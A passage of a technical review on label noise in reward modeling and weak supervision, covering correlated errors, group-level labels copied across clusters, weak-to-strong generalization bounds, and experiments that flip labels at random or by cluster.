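Under that assumption, a vote for a label from a source with accuracy p multiplies the odds of that label by p/(1 − p). Starting from even odds, one vote from a source with 80 percent accuracy gives odds of 4 to 1. Three such votes for the same label give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98 percent.

The calculation goes wrong if some of the sources share their mistakes. Suppose two sources with 80 percent accuracy label a reply good, and a third with 90 percent accuracy labels it bad. If all three are independent, the odds are 16 to 9 that the reply is good. If the first two are copies of each other, they count as one vote, and the odds are 4 to 9. Treating the copies as independent counts the same judgment twice, so it outweighs the judgment of the more accurate source.

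Shared mistakes also distort estimates of accuracy. Sala, Varma and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Resolution Weak Supervision for Sequential Data*, estimate accuracy without any correct labels, by measuring how often sources agree. In the simplest case, each vote is +1 or −1, and a source with accuracy p has a score of a = 2p − 1. For two conditionally independent sources, the average product of their votes, A₁₂, equals a₁a₂. Three such sources give three equations, which lead to

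a₁ = √(A₁₂A₁₃ / A₂₃).

If all three sources are 80 percent accurate, each pair agrees 68 percent of the time and the average products are all 0.36. The formula then gives a₁ = 0.6, which is correct. But if sources 1 and 2 are copies, they always agree, so A₁₂ = 1. The formula therefore estimates the accuracy of both copies at 100 percent and that of the independent source at 68 percent.

Sala and colleagues faced this problem with group labels. To find interviews in television news, one source might label single frames by background color, while another labels a whole scene from its transcript. Labels at different levels are correlated, so the method needs a graph of which sources depend on which. Users can supply the graph or learn it from the sources' output. Across five video and sensor tasks, the method beat earlier weak supervision methods by an average of 24.2 points of F1. F1 is a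 score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of positives a model finds with the share of its positive labels that are right.

Another solution is to ignore redundant votes. Arachie and Huang turn each source's error rate into a linear equation that the correct labels must satisfy. A copy of a source repeats the same equation, so it adds no new constraint. They started a simulation with 100 copies of one source. As they gradually replaced the copies with different sources, their method's error fell toward zero, while majority voting improved little. However, their method requires someone to know or guess the error rates.

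Agrawal and colleagues use error rates as limits, looking for the simplest model that disagrees with each source on no more than a stated share of the items that source labels. For cluster A in the chatbot example, with its 80 polite refusals and 20 evasive answers, a limit of 20 percent would allow a model to relabel all the evasive answers, but it would not specify which 20 percent to relabel. The limit is right only if the rater judged the cluster correctly, because a judgment error would make 80 percent of its labels wrong.

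### Group labels as noisy individual labels

Nayak, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Classification Using Group-Level Labels*, treat a group's label as a noisy label for each of its members. Their data are satellite observations. A coarse satellite product marks a whole area as urban or burned, and software copies the mark to every location inside it. Two rates describe the noise: m, the share of positive locations that get a negative label, and n, the share of negative locations that get a positive one. The probability that a location with features x gets a positive copied label is then

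n + (1 − m − n) × (probability that the location is truly positive).

As with random flips, this noise shrinks the differences between locations but doesn't reverse them, as long as m + n is below 1.

The size of 1 − m − n matters in practice. For fires in California, m was 34 percent and n was 6 percent. A model trained only on group labels reached 76 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for one trained on 200 individual labels and 82 percent for one trained on both. For fires in Georgia, m was 89 percent and n was 4 percent, which leaves little signal. Group labels alone gave 53 percent accuracy, close to guessing, while 100 individual labels gave 69 percent and both together gave 71 percent. Georgia also had far fewer locations with group labels, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

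The formula requires that, among locations with the same correct label, those that get a wrong copied label look no different from the rest. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true. For example, farms often lie next to cities, so they are more likely than other non-urban land to fall inside an area marked urban.

In group-level feedback, the way clusters are formed nearly guarantees that this requirement fails. The satellite groups consist of nearby places, which may look quite different, but clusters consist of outputs with similar features, so an output's features largely determine which label it gets. If only the polite refusals in clusters A and B of the chatbot example count as good, all 20 evasive answers get the wrong label and none of the 50 blunt refusals do, so n is 20/70, or 29 percent, and m is zero. An evasive answer always has the copied label "good," so solving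 the formula for it gives (1 − 0.29) / 0.71 = 1. The noise correction therefore makes the model assign a probability of 1 to evasive answers being good.

In a simulation, Nayak and colleagues filled positive groups of 20 with a growing share of negative items, and their method still performed reasonably at low purity. This result may not carry over to groups formed by clustering, because they drew the negative items at random from the same distribution as all the other negatives. A clustering algorithm would be more likely to pick out negatives that resemble positives.

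*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured how uneven a language model's labeling errors can be. In a collection of computer science papers, the model correctly labeled 64.7 percent of the papers whose true category was "Database." Within that category, accuracy ranged from 81.0 percent in one cluster of papers to 21.6 percent in another. A correction based on the average would treat labels in the second cluster as far more reliable than they are. A newer language model made almost no labeling errors on some datasets, but its errors were still uneven on others.

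Their remedy estimates how reliable each cluster's labels are from how often a label matches those of similar or linked items, then requires more evidence before spreading labels in unreliable clusters. The reliability estimates raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, and nearly all of that gain came from estimating reliability by cluster instead of by category. Thapaliya and colleagues also warn that when neighboring items share a mistake, their agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Copied labels are the extreme case, because they always agree within a cluster.

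A worst-case guarantee avoids assumptions about where the errors fall, but it is loose. *ProtoPur* (2026) derives labels for individual items in pathology data from labels on whole groups. It guarantees that, with high probability, the trained model's error exceeds that of the best available model by at most twice the usual estimation error plus twice a bound on the label noise. The noise counts twice because it can make the chosen model look better than it is and the best model look worse. If 14 percent of the labels are wrong, as in the earlier example with a 5 percent judgment error rate and 10 percent atypical members, label noise could lower accuracy by up to 28 percentage points.

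### When a trained model corrects its labels

Trained models often do much better than that, and sometimes make fewer mistakes than their training labels contain. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains when this can happen. It calls the source of the labels the teacher and the model trained on them the student. In group-level feedback, the teacher is the rater's judgment together with the copying of the label across the group, and the student is the reward model. The paper does not treat the teacher's mistakes as random noise, because a fixed rule always gives the same item the same label.

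The explanation depends on an item's neighbors, such as the paraphrases of a text. A student is robust at an item if it gives that item and all its neighbors the same label. Suppose an item with a wrong label has many neighbors with correct labels. A robust student can't reproduce the wrong label without also mislabeling the neighbors, which would increase its training error. It therefore fits the labels best by giving the item the correct label.

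The expansion condition makes "many neighbors" precise. Take all the items with the same correct label, and separate those the teacher labeled correctly from those it got wrong. Now choose any large enough set U of correctly labeled items. Expansion with constant c requires that

share of wrongly labeled items with a neighbor in U > c × share of correctly labeled items in U.

When c is close to 1, the correctly labeled items have neighbors throughout the wrongly labeled ones, but when c is 0 they may have none there. The condition has to hold only for sets that the student's predictions could produce, so it depends on the student as well as the data.

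Let α be the teacher's error rate on these items, which must be below one half. Let D be the share of items on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and R the share at which the student isn't robust. If D and R are small enough, then

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αR / (1 − 2α).

Without expansion, the best general guarantee is D + α, which can never fall below the teacher's own error rate.

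Suppose 10 of 100 good replies have the wrong label. Suppose first that the wrong labels are scattered, so that each of those 10 replies has neighbors throughout the other 90 and c is close to 1. A fully robust student gives all 100 replies the same label, and "good" fits the data best because it disagrees with only the 10 wrong labels. With D = 0.1 and R = 0, the bound is about 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, half the teacher's error rate, while the student's actual error is zero.

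Suppose instead that the 10 wrong labels cover a whole cluster, and that no reply in it has a neighbor among the other 90. Now c = 0. A robust student can match every label, right and wrong, so D = 0 and the bound is 0.1, which is also the student's actual error. The number of wrong labels is the same as before, but the student doesn't correct any of them because they don't conflict with the labels of neighboring replies.

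Copying gives every output in a cluster the same label, so it can't produce the scattered errors that labeling outputs one at a time can. A wrongly labeled output can therefore have neighbors with the label it should have only in other clusters, and only if the student measures similarity differently from the clustering algorithm. For example, a rater might have marked other evasive answers as bad in a separate cluster. If the reward model represents the evasive answers in cluster A as close to those, it may override their copied label. It will probably keep them with the polite refusals if it relies on the same vectors as the clustering.

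Lang and colleagues give a similar example with movie reviews. Their teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible," negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise abstains. A student whose only input is which words are present can put all its weight on those two words and reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes. In their experiment, the student was instead a linear classifier on sentence embeddings from a pre-trained language model, and a review's neighbors were paraphrases of it.

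| Reviews | Expansion constant c | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones, as the bounds suggested. The simple formula gives a rough threshold for c. For a fully robust student that disagrees with the teacher at rate α, the bound drops below α only when c is above two-thirds, which lies between the two measured values. The evidence is limited to one dataset and one pair of keywords. Computing c exactly was also impractical, so Lang and colleagues used a random search that may have missed the worst sets.

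The student also had to label reviews on which the teacher had abstained. Its error on these was at most 16 percent for negative reviews and 29 percent for positive ones, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A second theorem covers such cases if the unlabeled items have enough neighbors among the labeled ones. A reward model must likewise be able to score replies outside the judged clusters.

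### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) later measured expansion outside text, applying the theory to a model that outlines cell nuclei in brain images and was trained on automatic labels. The bound on the model's error was 0.32. The observed error was 0.17, lower than the error rate of the labels. The bound was therefore informative, although it was nearly twice the observed error.

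In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) bring the theory closer to reward modeling. They train a process reward model, which scores each step in a chain of reasoning, on questions about how changing the activity of one gene affects another. Their version of the bound gives each label a probability of being right instead of treating it as either right or wrong. In practice, they choose labels using two scores, which measure how well several automatic judges agree about a step and how well they agree about the 20 most similar steps.

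About 62 percent of the labels scored high on both. Training on these alone gave an F1 of about 64 percent on a cell type absent from training, almost the same as training on every label. Adding steps that the judges disagreed on but whose neighbors were clear improved the result. That fits the idea that a student can learn from an item's neighbors when the item's own label is doubtful.

However, the proof requires neighbors to have the same correct label wherever the student is robust. Evasive answers that sit among polite refusals break that requirement. Both scores also measure agreement, so a mistake that all the judges make about a whole region would look highly reliable. One person's copied judgment is even harder to check, since no other judges can disagree with it.

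Mechanisms other than expansion can also correct a teacher's errors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves in simplified models that a student with a stronger penalty on complicated solutions can make up for a teacher whose penalty was too weak. It also shows that a student can learn easy features from the teacher while using its own pre-training for harder features that the teacher misses. This second mechanism might help a reward model built on a language model that already distinguishes candid replies from evasive ones. But that distinction doesn't determine which kind of reply should score higher, and the copied labels in cluster A treat both kinds as equally good.

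*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives exact conditions for a student to beat its teacher in one simple type of network. In two of the cases it analyzes, the student does so only if the parts of the target function above a certain complexity are negligible compared with the teacher's error. That condition depends on the total size of the teacher's error, not on which items it affects, so it is the same for a misjudged cluster as for an equal number of scattered mistakes.

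*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses Lang and colleagues' bound to argue for lowering the teacher's error rate while keeping the mix of training items similar. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error that depend on how well the teacher generalizes and how accurate the teacher's confidence is. It also recommends against training the student too long, because the student may start to fit the teacher's mistakes.

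Overtraining can undo the correction of scattered errors in the 100-reply example. A student that memorizes every label brings D down to zero, but it gives many neighboring replies different labels, so R increases and the bound no longer guarantees an improvement. The student's actual error rises from zero to the teacher's 10 percent. Stopping early can prevent this, but it doesn't help when a whole cluster is mislabeled, because the student can learn that cluster's label as easily as a correct one.

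## Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

An experimenter who deliberately flips correct labels knows which labels are wrong. They can then keep the number of errors fixed, change where the errors fall, and measure the effect on the trained model. Researchers have done this with image classifiers, language models, reward models and simulated robots.

### Flipping whole clusters of images

*The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment closest to a misjudged cluster. The researchers trained a neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network still recognized nearly 100 percent of new digits when they changed the labels of 20 percent of the training images at random, but accuracy fell to about 80 percent when they changed the same share of labels in whole clusters.

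The researchers formed the clusters by training a network on correct labels and taking the vector it computed for each image just before its final layer. They then ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on each class separately, picked one cluster per class and gave every image in it the same wrong label. This corrupted about 10 percent of the labels with ten clusters per class and about 50 percent with two. Each cluster has perfect purity because it contains images from only one class, so the experiment imitates judgment errors and contains no membership errors.

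Drory and colleagues explain the result by comparing the network to a nearest-neighbor classifier, which finds the training items most similar to a new item and picks the most common label among them. Suppose there are two possible labels and the classifier looks at 11 neighbors, each of which has the wrong label with probability 20 percent, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if at least six neighbors are wrong, which has probability

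sum over j from 6 to 11 of C(11, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8¹¹⁻ʲ ≈ 1.2 percent,

where C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose j neighbors out of 11. If the 11 labels are instead all right or all wrong together, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time.

Looking at more neighbors helps when errors are scattered. If 40 percent of the labels are wrong, the majority label among 11 neighbors is wrong about 25 percent of the time, and among 101 neighbors about 2 percent. When a whole cluster has the wrong label, extra neighbors help only if the search reaches well beyond the cluster and finds correct labels. In the chatbot example, the nearest neighbors of a new evasive answer would probably be the 20 evasive answers in cluster A, which are all labeled "good." The next nearest would be the polite refusals, which are also labeled "good," so a wider search would give the same result.

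The same reasoning applies when only some of the errors are concentrated. Suppose 20 percent of the labels are wrong, half of them in misjudged clusters that cover 10 percent of the data and half scattered over the rest. New items that resemble a misjudged cluster get the wrong label. Elsewhere, about 11 percent of the labels are wrong, and 11 neighbors give a wrong majority only about once in 1,900 cases. The classifier mislabels about 10 percent of new items, almost all of them in the misjudged clusters.

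A neural network's output often resembles a count of its neighbors' labels, although the network doesn't look them up. When Drory and colleagues randomized 30 percent of the labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network typically gave the correct class a probability of about 73 percent and each other class about 3 percent. These are the expected shares of each label among similar training images. The network was less confident than with clean labels, but its top choice was still correct, whereas for test digits near a flipped MNIST cluster the top choice was the wrong label.

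The comparison with neighbors is approximate. To check it, Drory and colleagues chose the best-matching number of neighbors, between 10 and 300, separately for each image, which makes the match look closer than a fixed number would. They also stopped training early to keep the network from memorizing scattered errors. They formed the clusters from the vectors of a network trained for the same task. A reward model that groups replies differently might correct some of the errors.

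### Flips near and far from a class boundary

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, asked which arrangement of wrong labels does the most harm. If flips have nothing to do with an item's features, accuracy stays high up to a threshold and then collapses. Suppose there are c classes, and a share ε of the labels changes to one of the other classes at random. The correct label remains the most common one among similar items as long as

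1 − ε > ε / (c − 1), or equivalently ε < (c − 1) / c.

With ten classes and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, the correct label remains the most common until 90 percent of labels are wrong. If all the wrong labels in a class are the same, this threshold falls to 50 percent. Drory and colleagues saw accuracy drop at about these two levels. A comparison between two replies has only two possible labels, so the threshold for reward models is always 50 percent. Image networks that tolerate 80 percent noise are therefore a poor guide to how much noise a reward model can tolerate.

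Flips that depend on an item's features can lower accuracy at rates far below these thresholds. Oyen and colleagues generated points from up to ten classes, some of which overlapped, and trained a small neural network on 100 points per class. Flips far from the boundaries between classes did the most harm, lowering accuracy significantly even when only 10 or 20 percent of the labels were wrong.

This fits the earlier point that a wrong judgment does more harm in a purer cluster. If 55 percent of a cluster's members are good, labeling the cluster "bad" instead of "good" raises the share of wrong labels only from 45 to 55 percent. If 95 percent are good, the same mistake raises it from 5 to 95 percent.

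A class boundary is where the correct label changes, and it may not coincide with the edge of a cluster. An evasive answer might be at the edge of cluster A because its wording is unusual, even though the guidelines clearly rank it below a blunt refusal. Mislabeling it would then do as much harm as other errors far from a class boundary.

The differences were smaller on real photographs. Oyen and colleagues flipped CIFAR-10 labels according to how closely each image resembled the average image of another class, and compared this with flipping labels at random within each class. They tested both kinds of noise on four training methods designed to tolerate it. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, average accuracy was less than half a point lower when the flips depended on the image. With 40 percent flipped and two possible wrong labels per image, accuracy was 77 percent for image-dependent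 flips and 82 percent for random ones. With only one possible wrong label, image-dependent flips gave the higher accuracy, 74 percent compared with 72. Noise that depends on features is therefore not always worse, and flipping labels on images that resemble another class is a much milder test than flipping whole clusters.

### Errors that agree with one another in text classifiers

Recent tests on language models also found that scattered errors do limited damage. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped labels at random while training three older or smaller language models to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones.

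| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Flipping a fifth of the labels lowered scores by less than four points. The losses grew quickly near the 50 percent threshold, which is consistent with the nearest-neighbor calculation. Llama-2 did slightly better with 30 percent of the labels flipped than with clean ones, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Random flips may also understate the harm from real labeling errors. The paper cites a 2022 finding by Dawei Zhu and colleagues that BERT, an earlier language model, performed well despite artificial noise but did substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the text.

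Wrong labels can do more harm when they repeat the same mistake, even if they are spread throughout a class. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a text classifier to choose among options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples and their labels. The classifier answered 86.9 percent of the test questions correctly. Changing 20 percent of the training labels to other options at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when each wrong label was instead the option that classifiers most easily confused with the right one.

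When two labels are almost equally common, errors that agree with each other can change which one is more common. Suppose 55 percent of similar tickets belong to department A and 45 percent to department B. If a fifth of the A tickets are labeled B and a fifth of the B tickets are labeled C, then 44 percent of the labels are A and 47 percent are B, so the classifier learns the wrong answer. If each department's mislabeled tickets were instead spread evenly over the other 11 departments, about 45 percent of the labels would be A and 37 percent would be B, and the classifier would still learn A.

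Khan and Misri trained only one classifier for each kind of noise. Their test also combined two changes, because the wrong labels agreed with one another and named an option that was easy to confuse with the right one. They did not test wrong labels that agreed on an arbitrary option. They also identified the confusing options from the test questions, which may have exaggerated the loss. Errors like these do occur naturally, though. When a model from another family labeled the test questions, it chose the confusing option in 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions.

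Systematic errors can also spread to new text when no one flips labels on purpose. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) trained a smaller model to find names in text, using labels from a large language model. On test passages, the large model had also made an error in the same place in 79 percent of cases where the smaller model missed a name, 81 percent where it marked only part of a name, and 55 percent where it assigned a name to the wrong category.

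The smaller model could not have memorized these mistakes, because they occurred in passages it wasn't trained on. Some of the overlap may come from names that are hard for any model to find, so the percentages don't measure inheritance alone. Still, the difference between kinds of error suggests that a model is more likely to inherit mistakes that follow a regular pattern, such as always leaving out part of a name.

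### Random flips in reward models

Random label flips affect reward models in a way that the usual accuracy test can miss. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset collected by Anthropic, after randomly flipping between 0 and 50 percent of the labels.

Wu was studying choice blindness, people's tendency not to notice when someone swaps a choice they have just made. In a related experiment, 50 participants picked the better of two chatbot replies and then explained their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91 percent of these swaps. If an interface recorded a choice the wrong way round in group-level feedback, asking the rater for a reason might not expose the mistake before software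 copied it.

The table gives Wu's results for accuracy and for the correlation between a reply's length and its score. The last column is calculated from the Bradley–Terry model, described below. The accuracy figures are for the smaller model, which was right on about 67 percent of test comparisons when trained on unaltered labels.

| Labels flipped | Drop in accuracy (points) | Correlation of score with length | Calculated gap if the clean gap is 2 points |
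|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 | 0 |

Accuracy misses much of the damage because it measures only which reply scored higher. The reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred reply outscores the other, fell much faster than accuracy. Wu estimates that the margin halved when 16.3 percent of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6 percent for the larger one.

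The Bradley–Terry model predicts this kind of loss. If people prefer reply A to reply B with probability p, random flips at rate η change that to (1 − 2η)p + η, as in the decision-tree example, and the best-fitting gap is

log [((1 − 2η)p + η) / (1 − (1 − 2η)p − η)].

With clean labels, a gap of 2 points means p is 88 percent. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, A wins 73 percent of the time and the gap shrinks to about 1 point. The gap doesn't change sign until half the labels are wrong. According to the formula, a gap of 4 points halves at a flip rate of about 10 percent, and a very small gap halves at 25 percent. The smaller model's 16.3 percent falls within this range. The larger model kept its margin at higher flip rates than the formula predicts, perhaps because a real model trained for a single pass doesn't fit the labels perfectly.

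Label noise may change how a model ranks many pairs even when its accuracy barely changes. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 20.4 percent of test comparisons differently from the model trained on clean labels, but its accuracy was only 4.5 points lower. This would happen if about 12 percent of the comparisons changed from right to wrong and 8 percent changed from wrong to right. Noisy labels may not account for all of these changes. In Khan and Misri's experiment, two classifiers trained on the same clean labels with different random seeds gave different answers on 9.5 percent of the questions.

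As the labels became less informative, the reward model relied more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with unaltered labels to 0.29 with 30 percent flipped. With 50 percent flipped it fell to 0.15, because nearly all the scores had moved close to zero. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, was still 0.39, so a model trained on completely random preferences can still favor some replies consistently. Wu compares the 0.39 with the clean model's 0.16, but the two figures use different measures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reliance on length grew.

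Flipping labels also made the reward models worse at choosing replies. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 replies, had a reward model pick the highest-scoring one, and scored that reply with the clean reward model. Picking the best of 64 raised the clean score by 0.335 when the reward model had trained on unaltered labels, and by almost nothing when half the labels were flipped. Every corrupted reward model still gave its chosen replies higher scores as the number of replies to choose from grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress.

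Random noise mainly made the smaller model less confident. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 50 percent, the share of comparisons it got right with high confidence fell from 39 percent to almost zero, but the share it got wrong with high confidence didn't increase. A misjudged cluster should have the opposite effect, because copies of a label that all agree make a model overconfident.

A larger reward model also tolerated considerable random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better." They replaced some labels with random ones and tested the model on RewardBench, a public set of comparisons. Accuracy fell from 84 percent with the original labels to 80 percent with a quarter of them replaced, 76 percent with half replaced and 72 percent with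 three-quarters replaced.

The corruption is less severe than these replacement rates suggest. If one reply is better, a label chosen at random from the seven levels still favors it with probability 3/7, rates the replies equal with probability 1/7, and favors the worse reply with probability 3/7. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses only 21 percent of all labels, and replacing three-quarters reverses 32 percent.

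Errors in the strength of a preference did even less damage. Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down at random, which can turn "slightly better" into "equal" but can't reverse a preference. Accuracy stayed between 81 and 85 percent, even when they altered every label. Although they call these errors systematic, the direction of each shift didn't depend on the content of the replies, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a rater consistently overrated warmly worded replies.

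### Flips on close comparisons

A rater who compares clusters correctly still produces some reversed pairs, most of them close in quality. Wu found that such errors do a lot of harm, although Oyen and colleagues' results suggest they should do little. Wu flipped 30 percent of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest reward margins or those with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward margin in both models, while flipping the clear ones left it largely intact. The smaller model disagreed with the model trained on clean labels on 40 percent of test comparisons after flips on close pairs and on 23 percent after flips on clear pairs.

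Wu suggests that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. This fits the Bradley–Terry loss when the labels are correct, because the loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks confidently. But the loss gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict a confident ranking, so flipping the label of a clear pair should also have a strong effect, and the training weights alone don't explain the result.

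Experiments with simulated robots suggest that the reason a comparison is close matters. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained robots from comparisons between short stretches of movement. A program labeled the comparisons correctly using the true reward, and they then flipped 10 to 40 percent of the labels according to various rules. The table shows the final reward (higher is better), averaged over five runs, when 30 percent of the labels were wrong.

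| Comparisons with flipped labels | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Movements that the reward model scored almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements with almost equal scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Movements that differed greatly in the force at the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |

On HalfCheetah, flipping the labels on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally cut the reward from 473 to 182, a large drop compared with the variation between runs. The average was also lower on Quadruped, but the runs varied so much that this could easily be chance. On Walker, random flips gave a worse average than these flips did.

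Li and colleagues tested eight kinds of non-random flips on these three robots at four noise levels. In 65 of the 96 comparisons, the average reward was lower than with random flips. On three tasks with a robot arm, it was lower in about four-fifths of the comparisons. These counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the non-random rules for a given task and noise level are compared with the same five random-flip runs. If those runs went unusually well, all the non-random rules would look worse. Li and colleagues also tried several settings for one of the combined rules before choosing which to report, which may have exaggerated its harm.

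The training method was also better suited to random flips. Most of the runs used RIME, an algorithm designed to find and correct wrong labels that fall at random. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME might also easily detect some regular patterns, such as errors on every pair with a large difference in force, which could explain why those flips did relatively little damage on Walker. With an algorithm that had no noise filter, most flip rules had no consistent ranking, although one combined rule was worse than random flips in 91 percent of its tests.

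A reward model may give two movements almost equal scores because they are about equally good, in which case reversing the label does little harm. It may also do so because it has not yet learned which is better, in which case a correct label would help it learn and a wrong one trains it to prefer the worse movement. Li and colleagues' rule relied on the current predictions of the reward model being trained, so it could keep flipping the labels most useful for training it.

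Errors can do little harm when the two outcomes being compared are alike. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used a vision-language model to compare pictures of a cart balancing a pole, and 46 percent of its preferences were wrong, mostly where the pole leaned at nearly the same angle in both pictures. A robot trained on these preferences scored −201, where zero is best, while one trained with the same share of preferences flipped at random scored −2,237. In a harder task, where a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal, the model's error rate was the same, but the robot failed with either kind of error.

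With group-level feedback, then, mislabeling a pair can be safe only if the two replies are actually close in quality. A clustering algorithm or reward model may treat two replies as similar even though they differ in a way that matters, as an evasive answer and a polite refusal do.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports better results for noise that falls mainly on close cases. Its labels record which of two preferences is stronger, and its training method remained robust when simulated annotators made most of their mistakes on preferences of similar strength. However, those mistakes affected only how far apart the replies should score, whereas Wu and Li and colleagues reversed the labels for which reply or movement was better.

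### The missing test of whole clusters

Most tests of preference training still flip labels at random. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, flips 20 percent of preference labels to test a method for correcting them. Some researchers now assume that the chance of a flip depends on the content of the replies, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) bases a noise-tolerant loss function on this assumption. But nobody seems to have trained a reward model on preferences flipped one whole cluster at a time. The results from image classifiers suggest that scattered flips are easier to handle than clustered ones.

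The Bradley–Terry model suggests roughly what such an experiment might find. Suppose the true gap in every comparison is 2 points, and 20 percent of the labels are wrong. If the errors are scattered, every gap shrinks to about 1 point, but the replies stay in the right order. If the errors cover whole clusters that resemble nothing else in the data, the gap stays at 2 points in 80 percent of the comparisons and reverses to −2 in the other 20 percent.

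| Wrong labels | Average gap | Comparisons in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 100% |
| 20%, scattered | 1.0 | 100% |
| 20%, in whole clusters | 1.2 | 80% |

The average gap is slightly larger when the errors are concentrated, even though a fifth of the comparisons are now in the wrong order. So a shrinking reward margin would be a poor warning of misjudged clusters, although it reveals scattered noise that accuracy misses. Accuracy would reveal misjudged clusters only if a person had judged the test comparisons separately. If the test labels came from the same cluster judgments, they would contain the same mistakes, and the reward model would appear 100 percent accurate.

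## Experiments in which people or simulated people judge whole groups

The two direct tests of group-level feedback trained simulated robots, for which a program can calculate the true reward of any movement. Wrong labels arose as they would in normal use, because clusters overlapped in quality or a rater preferred the wrong cluster. Neither research team corrupted labels on purpose.

### Ranking clusters on a map

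Zhang and colleagues' method, CLRVis (cluster rankings with visual assistance), shows the user a map of 2,000 states in each round. Each state is a single moment of the robot's movement, and hovering over its point brings up a picture of that moment. The user circles clusters of states that deserve about the same reward and ranks the clusters. The software then labels every state in a higher-ranked cluster as better than every state in a lower-ranked one. Ranking five clusters of 40 states each, for example, would produce 16,000 labels.

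The CLRVis experiments used three tasks. Reacher, a robot arm, had to move to a fixed point. Swimmer, a snake-like robot, had to curl into a horseshoe, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot, had to stand on its head. A simulated user did most of the ranking. It found clusters on the map with an algorithm, dropped those that were very small or unusually varied, and chose some that were evenly spaced from worst to best. It then ranked them by their true average reward, so it never made a judgment error, and all the wrong labels came from clusters that overlapped in quality.

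In the baseline method, a simulated user compared two states at a time, spent three seconds on each comparison and was always right. Zhang and colleagues expected CLRVis to do better when human time was limited. They expected the baseline to match or overtake it when time was unlimited, because the baseline had fewer wrong labels.

The first prediction held on Reacher and HalfCheetah, but on Swimmer both methods learned the task quickly. The second was only partly right, because the baseline came close to CLRVis but never overtook it. On Reacher, the baseline needed 3,345 seconds of human time to reach its best performance, and CLRVis matched it in 1,330 seconds, about 2.5 times faster. On HalfCheetah, the baseline needed 12,489 seconds and CLRVis 1,800, about seven times faster.

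The wrong labels may have done so little harm because of how the simulated user chose clusters. Suppose it ranks five clusters of equal size, and the average rewards of neighboring clusters are two standard deviations apart. By the earlier formula for reversed pairs, 8 percent of pairs from neighboring clusters are in the wrong order. Almost no pairs from clusters farther apart are, so only about 3 percent of all labels are wrong. If neighboring clusters were one standard deviation apart, 12 percent of all labels would be wrong. Most of the wrong labels would also be for pairs of states of similar quality.

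The size of the time savings is uncertain, partly because the estimate for CLRVis comes from a few rounds that a person timed. CLRVis also used less human time per step of robot training, so its robots could practice longer on the same amount of feedback. That extra practice may account for part of the saving. When a real person replaced the simulated user on Reacher and Swimmer, in three runs each, the robots learned about as well or better. HalfCheetah was not tested with a real person because it would have taken too much of that person's time.

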